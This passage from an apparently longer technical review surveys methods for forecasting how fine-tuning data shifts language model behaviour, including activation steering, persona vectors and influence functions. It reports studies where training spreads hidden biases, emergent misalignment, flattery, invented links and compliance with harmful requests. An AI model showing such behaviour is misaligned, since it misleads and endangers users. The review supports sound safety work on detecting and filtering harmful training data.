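| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | +7.2 | −72.4 |

MDF's predictions for the panda and the UK were close to the actual changes. For Reagan, it correctly predicted an increase, but one only a seventh of the actual size. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but the model almost stopped naming the city. The predicted changes all lie between 7 and 13 points, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89. MDF ranked the four changes in the right order, though its predictions for Reagan and the panda differed by only 0.2 points.

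The New York result probably has little to do with the hidden bias. Training on ordinary data without the bias also cut the rate, to 0.8%. The rate was 2.6 points higher after training on the biased data, so the bias may have pushed the model slightly towards New York while something common to both datasets pushed it strongly away. Wang and colleagues call the result an anomaly and leave it to future work. To predict what the trained model will say, a developer needs to forecast both effects.

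MDF also underestimated the change in a larger model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct named the panda 63.4% of the time after training, and the forecast was 23.2%.

### Choosing the scaling factor

The forecasts depend heavily on $\alpha$. These are the rates at which Qwen3-14B named Reagan, using averages over different numbers of training examples:

| Examples averaged | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
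|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 15.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 9.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 3.2% |
| 256 | 3.0% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% | 10.0% |

Adding the average raises the rate and subtracting it lowers the rate, which is good evidence that the average contains something about Reagan. Four of the 8,747 examples are enough to show the direction. Every example in this dataset came from the biased source, and Wang and colleagues expect a mixed dataset to be harder. At $\alpha = 3$ the model starts to produce nonsense, and no value in the table is close to the true 98.4%.

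For their main results, Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the truth, a forecaster could not do this before training, because the truth is still unknown. Their appendix describes a different rule that a forecaster could follow, which is to choose the value that brings out the bias most strongly while the model remains coherent.

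But with this rule, MDF can never forecast a decrease. The range includes zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate found can't be below the current one. MDF would therefore have been wrong about New York whatever the data contained. A fairer procedure would choose $\alpha$ using datasets with known outcomes, then apply the same value to new ones. Wang and colleagues report that the best value varies a lot between models and tasks, so a developer might have to repeat this for each target model.

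They also count changes within a threshold as no change, and record such forecasts as 0%. The threshold differs between models and tasks. The 0% forecasts for all four favourites on ordinary data therefore mean that MDF predicted no notable change, not that the model would stop mentioning pandas.

Wang and colleagues ran a second test on safety. They tested Qwen3-14B on 200 attack prompts, and 40.75% of its answers were unsafe before training.

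| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

MDF correctly predicted that all four datasets would make the model less safe, but its predictions of how much were not very useful. They were off by 4.0 points on average, and predicting no change would have been off by 4.2. MDF also rated both sets of instructions as riskier than both sets of code, when the reverse was true, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes across the four datasets was −0.6.

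The results for the first dataset raise another doubt. Adding its average with $\alpha = 2$ gave the 47.25% unsafe rate in the table, but subtracting the same average gave 48.0%. If both adding and subtracting the average make the model less safe, the rise may come from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to the data. The results for the second dataset look more convincing, because subtracting its average left the unsafe rate almost unchanged.

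### How adding a vector differs from training

MDF adds the same vector to the activations for every question. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) explains that a training step changes activations only indirectly, by changing the weights. The change in activations can therefore be large for one question and negligible for another.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that training and adding vectors can have their strongest effects at different layers. They trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, changing only three neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how readily the unsafe behaviour spread to subjects such as cooking. It generally spread more when they trained early layers than late ones. When they instead added vectors to single layers of one of these models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without training it,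 the middle layers had the strongest effect, and early and late layers often had very little.

Adding a vector can therefore make a model give unsafe advice without showing how that advice would spread after training. This finding is a reason to check forecasts like MDF's against real training runs, though it does not directly refute MDF, because MDF changes all layers at once.

MDF's main advantage is speed. On one GPU, a panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds, while training took 2,519. For Gemma-3-12b-it, the forecast took 708 seconds and training took 7,371. These training runs were short, and a developer who can train the model in 42 minutes might prefer to do that and test the result. The time saved would matter more for a longer run, or for a developer comparing hundreds of datasets.

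### Predicting how one value affects others

Developers often train a model to hold a particular value, such as honesty, and want to know how this affects its other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained separate copies of four open models, each copy on one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

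Liu and colleagues used both supervised fine-tuning on answers that follow the value and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Public preference data covered only 49 of the 66 values well enough for DPO, so the results for each of the eight combinations of model and method form a table with 49 rows, for the values trained, and 66 columns, for the values tested.

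To test a value, they put the model in situations where two values recommend different actions. In 11,188 such scenarios, a language model scored how well each response followed the value in question. Let $a$ be the original model's average score for value $v_2$, between 0 and 1, and let $a'$ be its score after training on value $v_1$. An increase counts as a share of the room left for it, as in the measure from Domingues and colleagues, and a decrease counts as a share of the original score:

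$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

Suppose the original model scores 0.60 for kindness. If training on honesty raises this to 0.70, the effect is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45 instead, the effect is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25.

To predict the table, Liu and colleagues extracted a persona vector for each value from the model before training it on any of them. For each pair of values, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They predicted that training on one value would strengthen the values whose vectors point in a similar direction.

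The best activation-based method had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing the values' written descriptions gave a correlation of only 0.05, so values that sound alike don't necessarily change together in training. Part of this gap comes from using examples of behaviour. When Liu and colleagues applied an ordinary text-comparison model to sample answers instead of the descriptions, it scored well above 0.05 but still below the activation-based method.

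No method of this kind could reach a correlation of 1, because the similarity between honesty and kindness is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect kindness more than the reverse. Liu and colleagues estimated the ceiling by making each table symmetrical and correlating it with the original, which gave about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 is about half that ceiling, and squaring it suggests the similarities account for roughly a fifth of the variation in the ranking. The similarities could help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but they are too weak a predictor to replace the tests.

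These forecasts are also made for each value rather than for each dataset. The vectors come from generic examples that the model itself writes, not from the 4,000 preference pairs used to train each value, so two very different honesty datasets would get the same forecast.

The similarities hardly depend on the model either. Across the eight combinations, the tables of vector similarities had an average rank correlation of 0.84. A developer without access to the target model could therefore perhaps extract the vectors from an open one. But this also means that the similarities contain little information about how one model will differ from another, which was the weak point of Chen and colleagues' text-only forecaster.

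Liu and colleagues also used the vectors to study several values at once. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then tried to make each trained model depart from its values by adding contradictory text to the conversation. Models whose six vectors pointed in similar directions held to their values better, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions had no significant relationship with this robustness.

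### Predicting which questions will go wrong

A forecaster can also read the model's activations on the test questions instead of the dataset. As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that activations from before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will draw misaligned answers. They used only the activations on the question, before the model began its answer.

Zhang and colleagues used 320 questions from a harmfulness test and 1,414 ordinary user questions. They measured how strongly each question's activation $a_i$ points along each of 150 random directions $d_j$ by calculating $(a_i^\top d_j)^2$. They then fitted a lasso regression, which gives most of its inputs a weight of zero, to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to each question would be. On questions left out of the fitting, the predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmlessness.

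Random directions work to some extent, even though they contain no information about harm. The base model's harmlessness scores also partly predict those of the fine-tuned models. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two question by question, the average correlation was about 0.3.

The regression learns from the answers of a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it can't yet make a forecast from scratch. A developer could fit it after one training run and use it to choose questions for testing the next model, but the fit might not hold for a different dataset. Zhang and colleagues point out that narrow datasets do not all cause problems on the same questions, as they would if the original model alone determined the outcome.

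One of their measurements does involve the dataset. Before fine-tuning, they calculated how much the model's activations on the training prompts overlapped with its activations on each test question. Questions with more overlap tended to change in the same direction as the training prompts after training. A forecaster could calculate this overlap in advance to find the questions that training is most likely to affect.

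### Access to the weights, and a behaviour to look for

Nearly all of these methods need the target model's activations, which require access to its weights. Wang and colleagues tested only open models for this reason. A company can use these methods on its own models, but customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service don't have the weights. Outsiders can often only read the dataset's text, though the decomposed forecaster shows that this can work fairly well. Nobody has yet run persona vectors or MDF on AlignmentForecastBench, so it is unclear how much access to activations would improve on reading the text alone.

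Most of the methods also need someone to name the behaviour first. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used eight persona vectors, and a dataset that encouraged a ninth trait might have looked harmless on all eight. MDF is slightly more flexible, because a forecaster could ask the altered model open questions. But Wang and colleagues only counted mentions of a target they had chosen, and someone who checked the owl-loving model's number sequences for pandas would have found nothing wrong.

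In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) partly remove the need to decide beforehand which behaviours to look for. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a model's activations into thousands of features, which it finds by itself. Only a few features are active on any given text, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as religious language or a refusal.

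Their method works on preference data, where each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. For every pair, they record which features are more active in the chosen answer. They group related features, and also group examples on similar topics. For each group of examples $B_k$ and group of features $m$, they then calculate

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \underset{i \in B_k}{\text{mean}}\,(u_{i,m}) - \underset{i \notin B_k}{\text{mean}}\,(u_{i,m})$$

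where $u_{i,m}$ is positive if the features appear more in the chosen answer of pair $i$ and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. Subtracting the average for the other examples removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer. A language model then describes each group in words, so that a person can read a list of what the data seems to teach.

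Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a public preference dataset, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it. The predicted changes in features explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes. A version that looked for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because each kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures are for prompts taken from Dolci itself, so they measure in-domain forecasts.

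The list also showed that some of Dolci's chosen answers comply with unsafe requests, which suggested that training would weaken the model's safeguards on other inputs. Standard tests of resistance to harmful requests confirmed this. Other entries pointed to flattery in answers about physics and invented links in answers on sensitive subjects, and both increased after training.

Bhalla and colleagues selected these examples as some of the most interesting, and they do not report how many other entries on the list yielded nothing. The method also benefits from having a rejected answer to compare with each chosen one. Ordinary fine-tuning data has no rejected answers. Bhalla and colleagues built a variant for such data and used it to find a large group of questionable fan fiction examples, but they validated their forecasts only on preference training.

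## Estimating the effect of training examples with influence functions

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a given behaviour. A developer who knew these contributions before training could add them up to predict the effect of the whole dataset, and remove the examples that would do harm. The best-known tool for this is the influence function, a decades-old method from statistics. It uses gradients to estimate how a trained model would change if one example counted for slightly more or less in training.

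### Deriving the influence function

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ trains on $n$ examples, and the loss of each example, $\ell_i$, has an importance $w_i$. An importance of 1 is normal, and an importance of 0 removes the example. Training looks for the weights that minimise the total loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

At the minimum, $\theta^*$, no small change to the weights reduces the total, so the gradients of the examples cancel out:

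$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) = 0$$

If the importance of example $m$ rises by a tiny amount, the minimum moves, and the gradients must cancel again at the new minimum. Differentiating the equation with respect to $w_m$ gives

$$\nabla \ell_m(\theta^*) + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_m} = 0$$

The first term is the extra pull of example $m$. The second is the change in the total gradient as the weights move in response. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly the gradient changes when each weight moves. Solving for the movement gives

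$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_m} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_m(\theta^*)$$

The right-hand side is an inverse-Hessian product, which converts a training example's gradient into a change in the weights. The same gradient moves the weights much further in directions where the loss is almost flat than in directions where it curves steeply.

Developers care about behaviour rather than weights. Let $\phi$ be a measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. By the chain rule, the influence of example $m$ on $\phi$ is

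$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m(\theta^*)$$

Removing an example lowers its importance from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect of removal is this number with its sign reversed. The predicted effect of removing several examples is the sum of their individual predicted effects.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single weight, $\theta$, and its loss on each number $x$ in the training data is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. If the training data is 1, 2, 3 and 10, the value of $\theta$ that minimises the total loss is the mean, 4.

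The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Each number adds 1 to the Hessian, so $H$ = 4. The influence of the 10 on the mean is therefore 6/4 = 1.5, and the predicted mean without it is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The prediction is wrong because it uses the Hessian for all four numbers, but removing the 10 reduces the Hessian to 3. Dividing the 6 by 3 would have given the correct change.

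The error shrinks when each example is a smaller part of the data. With 100 copies of each number, removing a single 10 lowers the mean by 6/399, close to the predicted 6/400. But removing all 100 copies of the 10 brings back the original error, with a predicted mean of 2.5 and a true mean of 2. Influence functions are more reliable for small changes to a dataset than for large ones, but a forecaster wants to know the effect of adding an entire dataset.

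### Versions for large models

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Practical methods avoid calculating it in full.

EK-FAC handles each weight matrix separately, so it ignores interactions between the weights of different layers. It approximates each matrix's part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that part would have 16.8 million rows and as many columns. EK-FAC approximates it with two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and a set of scaling factors. In 2023, Grosse and others used EK-FAC to calculate influence functions for large language models.

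Gradient similarity ignores the Hessian and scores a training example by how closely its gradient matches the behaviour's gradient. This is much faster than using influence functions, but it can rank the examples differently. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The behaviour's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (10, 0) and example B's is (0, 1). Taking the dot product of each example's gradient with the behaviour's gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. If each component of the example's gradient is first divided by the curvature along that weight, A scores 0.1 and B scores 1, so B ranks above A.

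TRAK, also from 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to make it much shorter while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. It then averages the scores over several trained models or checkpoints. The compression loses some detail, and every extra model requires another training run.

Datamodels use no gradients. A researcher trains the model on many random subsets of the data, often thousands, and records the behaviour each time. They then fit a simple sum:

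$$\hat{f}(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Here $S$ is a subset, $b$ is a constant and $c_i$ is the estimated effect of including example $i$. A datamodel is fitted to the results of real training runs, so it does not assume that training reached a minimum. However, fitting one takes thousands of runs, which few developers could afford for a large model. The sum also has no term for examples that were in none of the subsets, so it cannot estimate the effect of new data.

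The choice of attribution method affects which training examples appear responsible for a model's behaviour. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods' rankings of training examples agreed moderately when the methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients, and much less when they used different kinds.

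### Differentiating through the whole run

EK-FAC relies on the derivation above, which assumes the trained model has reached a minimum. Fine-tuning often stops well before that point, after one or a few passes over the data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops this assumption by differentiating through every step of the training run.

The four numbers show the difference. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0 and training takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step moves $\theta$ to 1.6 and the second moves it to 2.56. The importance of the 10 affects both steps:

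- In the first step, the 10 pulls $\theta$ up by 0.1 × 10 = 1.
- The second step keeps only 0.6 of that, because all four numbers resist the earlier movement.
- The second step also adds a new pull of 0.1 × (10 − 1.6) = 0.84.

The influence of the 10 is 0.6 + 0.84 = 1.44. Training for two steps gives 2.56 with the 10 and 1.02 without it, so its actual effect is 2.56 − 1.02 = 1.54. The formula that assumes training has reached a minimum predicts 7.44/4 = 1.86.

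For a real model, the same calculation is

$$\nabla_w \phi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}$$

where $s_t$ is the state of training after $t$ steps and $h_t$ is the update that produces the next state. The second factor shows how the importance of each example changed that update, and the first shows how much the final behaviour depends on the result. The software starts at the end of the run and works backwards. It recomputes earlier states when it needs them, since storing them all would take too much memory.

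MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one GPU to attribute one prediction of a small image classifier, three to five times as long as training the classifier. EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long as one training run. But MAGIC must repeat its calculation for every prediction, whereas the other two take hardly any longer as the number of predictions grows.

MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's importance must have a small and steady effect on the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth in this sense, and finding a version that is can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training the model normally for a few hundred steps first was often sufficient, but MAGIC then can't estimate the effect of the data used in those steps.

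### The linear datamodelling score

Researchers usually test attribution methods with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They remove a random part of the training data, such as 1%, retrain the model and record its loss on a test example. They repeat this with many random removals and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the losses predicted by the attribution method and the actual losses. The LDS is the average of this correlation over the test examples, so a perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

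Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.96 for MAGIC on an image classifier after removing 1% of the data, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual losses, but those of EK-FAC and TRAK had the wrong order of magnitude.

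The LDS counts every test example separately, so a good score with MAGIC requires a backward pass, or replay, for each one. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this cost with a method called SPELL. Because differentiation is linear, one replay can measure any weighted combination of test examples. SPELL measures a few well-chosen combinations and estimates the influences for each test example from them. (A developer who wants only the average over all the test questions needs just one replay.)

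They tested SPELL with 500 test examples on an image classifier and on a 92-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on short stories.

| Model | Data removed | MAGIC, 500 replays | SPELL, 100 replays | SPELL, 50 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 1% | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Image classifier | 5% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Language model | 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Language model | 5% | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

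With a fifth of the replays, SPELL gets about half of MAGIC's score. A companion method, MAGE, recovers the image classifier's raw influence values much more accurately than SPELL, with a relative error of 0.16 compared with 0.78 at 100 replays. But its LDS is only 0.34, because MAGE concentrates on test examples with large influences and the LDS weights all test examples equally.

MAGIC's score on the image classifier falls as more data is left out, as the example with four numbers suggests. The language model's score does not fall when the share left out rises from 1% to 5%. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes a pretrained model less than training from scratch changes a new one, but the two experiments differ in many other ways.

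A high LDS is limited evidence that a method could forecast generalisation. The score measures how well the method predicts the effects of small random deletions from a dataset the model has already trained on. The method also usually predicts loss on single test examples, which, as the first section explained, is easier to predict than behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### The argument that influence functions are fragile

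In 2021, Basu, Pope and Feizi argued that influence function estimates are fragile in deep learning. The derivation works best when the loss has a single lowest point that moves slightly when an example's importance changes, but the loss of a neural network has no such point. Ilyas and Engstrom, summarising this work and later studies, say that even the best estimates before MAGIC typically correlated only moderately with the results of retraining.

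Bae and others argued in 2022 that the usual influence estimates are closer to the effect of continuing to train the finished model, with an example given less weight and a penalty for moving far from that model, than to the effect of retraining without the example. Retraining starts from the beginning and may produce quite a different model. The estimates may still be useful for finding examples that support a behaviour, but they do not show what the model would have been like without those examples.

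MAGIC partly answers both objections. It predicts the results of actual retraining, and is very accurate when only a small part of the training data is removed. This suggests that the earlier failure came more from rough approximations of the derivative than from using a derivative to make predictions.

However, these results are for training runs with no randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that the only difference between two runs is the data. Without this, the expected error of a prediction $\hat{f}$ has two parts:

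$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f} - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first part. The second part is the variation between runs on the same data, which no attribution method can predict from the data. Developers who do not know their run's random choices in advance can average MAGIC's predictions over several sets of choices, but this forecasts the average model and requires a training run and a replay for each set.

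### The scores need a trained model

Nearly all of these scores require training on the data first, which is the main problem for forecasters. EK-FAC normally takes its gradients from the finished model, datamodels need many finished models, and MAGIC works backwards through a completed run. A developer can use the scores to improve a dataset after a first run, but this is closer to diagnosing a problem in the data than to predicting it before training.

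One version uses only the starting model, $\theta_0$. If training took a single step on the whole dataset with learning rate $\eta$, the behaviour would change by approximately

$$\phi(\theta_1) - \phi(\theta_0) \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla\phi(\theta_0)^\top \nabla\ell_i(\theta_0)$$

This counts as a forecast because a developer can calculate every term before training. To cover a longer run, they can multiply the result by the number of steps. For ordinary gradient descent, this is the same derivative that MAGIC calculates, but with every example's importance set to 0 instead of 1.

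The approximation gets worse as training continues, because it assumes that each example has the same effect at every step as it did at the start. In the example with four numbers, the 10 raises $\theta$ by 1 in the first step. The table compares the estimate from the starting point with the actual difference between training with and without the 10.

| Training steps | Estimated effect of the 10 | Actual effect |
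|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.03 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.00 |

The estimate is exact for one step and ten times too large after 20 steps. In a language model, the direction in which an example pushes the model can also change during training. Bad career advice may at first teach the model to be careless in general, and later teach it only which courses to recommend. A sum of separate effects can't represent examples that matter only in combination, as might be the case with the harmless facts about Hitler.

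The forecaster also has to choose $\phi$ before seeing any of the trained model's answers. They could write a few misaligned answers and estimate whether training on the data would make those answers more likely, but they would have to guess what kind of misalignment to test for.

### Which bad advice causes misalignment

Attribution has helped clarify which training examples cause emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether all the examples contribute equally. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which the model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of 44 open-ended questions, up from under 5% before this training.

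The misaligned model first answered each question ten times, and a second model, Qwen 3 32B, scored the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment. Each answer's weight was its score minus the average score for that question. If the average was 4, an answer scoring 1 got a weight of −3 and an answer scoring 8 got a weight of 4. The weighted gradients of these answers made up the gradient of the behaviour. Subtracting the average removes features that all the answers share, such as being in English.

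Finally, they used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by influence, removed 20% of them and trained the original model again. They repeated each experiment 12 times with different random choices. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is.

| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
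| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

So some examples contributed more to the misalignment than others, and influence scores were better than harmfulness ratings for identifying them. But removing the worst fifth reduced misalignment by only about 5 percentage points, and the model was still badly misaligned.

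The scores were also predictive in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten groups by influence and trained a separate model on each, misalignment generally rose with influence. Training on the most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random group of the same size, and training on the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower. Gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC, so ignoring the Hessian seems to make little difference here.

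The most influential examples tend to be blatantly wrong. One tells a job applicant to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Another advises a future software developer to get a certificate in typewriting. The least influential examples are closer to unhelpful, such as one that recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Removing mild examples may have raised misalignment because the remaining data was more extreme on average.

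Paulo and colleagues tested whether influential examples can be identified by reading them. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm and other qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence did. The researchers have no convincing explanation of what else makes an example influential.

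Part of the difference comes from how well the model learns to give bad career advice. Training on only the least influential 20% of examples reduced the rate of bad advice on the training subject from about 95% to just under 80%. Influence scores may therefore measure how strongly an example teaches bad advice in general, as well as how far that behaviour spreads.

The ranking used the weights and answers of a model that was already misaligned, so none of this was a forecast. Paulo and colleagues also calculated the scores from the same 44 questions they used for testing, but this made little difference, since a ranking from only half the questions worked about as well on the full set.

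### Using one model's scores for another

Developers could avoid some of this circularity if influence scores from one model also worked for another. They could then calculate the scores once, on a model they had already trained on the data, and use them to choose data for the target model.

Paulo and colleagues compared scores from models in the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. On a dataset of bad advice about cars, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

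Correlations between estimates do not show which estimate is right, so they also retrained models on the filtered data. For OLMo 3 7B, filtering with scores from Qwen and Llama models usually helped, but filtering with OLMo's own scores had a larger effect. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also benefited more from their own scores. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes than models from other families. When one model's scores worked well for another, the second model's scores did not always work as well for the first.

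These results fit the pattern from earlier sections that the same data affects different models differently. Scores from a smaller proxy model would probably identify some of the important examples for a new target model and miss others.

### Influence on a concept

Influence functions that use the gradient of a particular answer can pick out training examples for the wrong features. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that recommended buying a weapon for revenge and mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, which had more to do with incidental details than with the violence.

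Their alternative replaces the answer with a direction in activation space, such as a persona vector for evil. If $v$ is this direction and $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the behaviour becomes

$$\phi(\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta)$$

The rest of the influence formula stays the same, but it now estimates how much each training example increases the model's activation along the evil direction when the model processes a test input $x$. For the answer about revenge, the highest-ranking examples were about subjects such as crime, slavery and conspiracy theories.

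Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained offensive opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics. Removing the examples with the most concept influence lowered the model's evil score more than removing examples selected using ordinary influence functions. For insecure code, training on the full mixed dataset gave an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on just the most influential examples gave a score roughly ten times higher.

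They also showed that concept influence simplifies to the projection difference, which compares the dataset's answers with the model's own answers along a persona vector, if we ignore the Hessian and assume that training on one input changes the activations on every other input in the same way. The projection difference is therefore a rough estimate of influence, and unlike concept influence, it needs only the untrained model.

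It is also much faster, scoring 1,000 examples in 142 seconds. Concept influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to estimate the Hessian. An even simpler method, which projects only the dataset's answers, took 57 seconds.

The fast methods did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with offensive opinions. They were less reliable on the mathematical mistakes, where the simplest method sometimes found none of the harmful examples. This is a serious weakness for forecasting, because developers can use only the fast methods before training, and those methods did worst on the least familiar kind of generalisation.

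On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, the simplest method did best. Training a base model on all the conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the method rated safest gave the same instruction score but an evil score of 0.8. The developer could have chosen those examples without a first training run. However, differences in evil score this small on a 100-point scale may not matter much in practice.

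### Probes for an unexpected behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used activations to trace a fault that nobody had deliberately put into the data. After training on 378,341 preference pairs, OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended with a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It usually refused the same requests without that instruction.

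They found 150 prompts that triggered the fault. For each one, they ran the trained model's harmful answer and the earlier model's harmless answer through the earlier model, and took the difference in activations. They used the average difference as their probe. They then calculated the same difference between the chosen and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe's direction. In most of the highest-ranking pairs, the request was harmful, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused.

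They removed the top pairs and repeated the preference training. They compared their method with others, including LESS, a form of gradient similarity, and a language model that rated how toxic each answer was.

| Pairs removed | Random | LESS | Probe | Toxicity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
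| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

*Share of harmful answers to requests with an added instruction*

LESS and the toxicity rating worked better for small removals, but the probe worked better for the largest one. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy when used to compare less similar examples. Their error bars cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Results from random removals ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%.

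Ranking all the pairs would cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the toxicity rating. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the probe's top 30,000 pairs worked even better than removing them, and reduced harmful answers to 1.7%. However, it lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%.

The probe came from the trained model's harmful answers, so it could not have predicted the fault. But a developer who keeps a probe for each fault they discover could score new preference pairs with the untrained model and check whether a known fault is likely to return.

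### Behaviours that no small set of examples explains

All these methods assume that some examples are more responsible for a behaviour than others. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found several behaviours for which this may not be true. They took a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B, trained it on 25,000 examples of ordinary assistant data, and studied seven resulting behaviours, including bold text, balanced "both sides" answers and telling users that their feelings are valid.

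For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, probes, activation differences and a language model that read every example. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this reduced the behaviour no more than removing random examples did. Removing the top 10% did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern". Deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. The main exception was refusal, which became less common after they removed the top examples.

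The methods did better on emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and, for each method, removed the half it ranked highest. With EK-FAC, the misalignment rate fell from 18.7% to 12.2%, barely lower than the 13.9% from removing a random half. A probe reduced it to 2.7%, and the language model that read the examples reduced it to zero.

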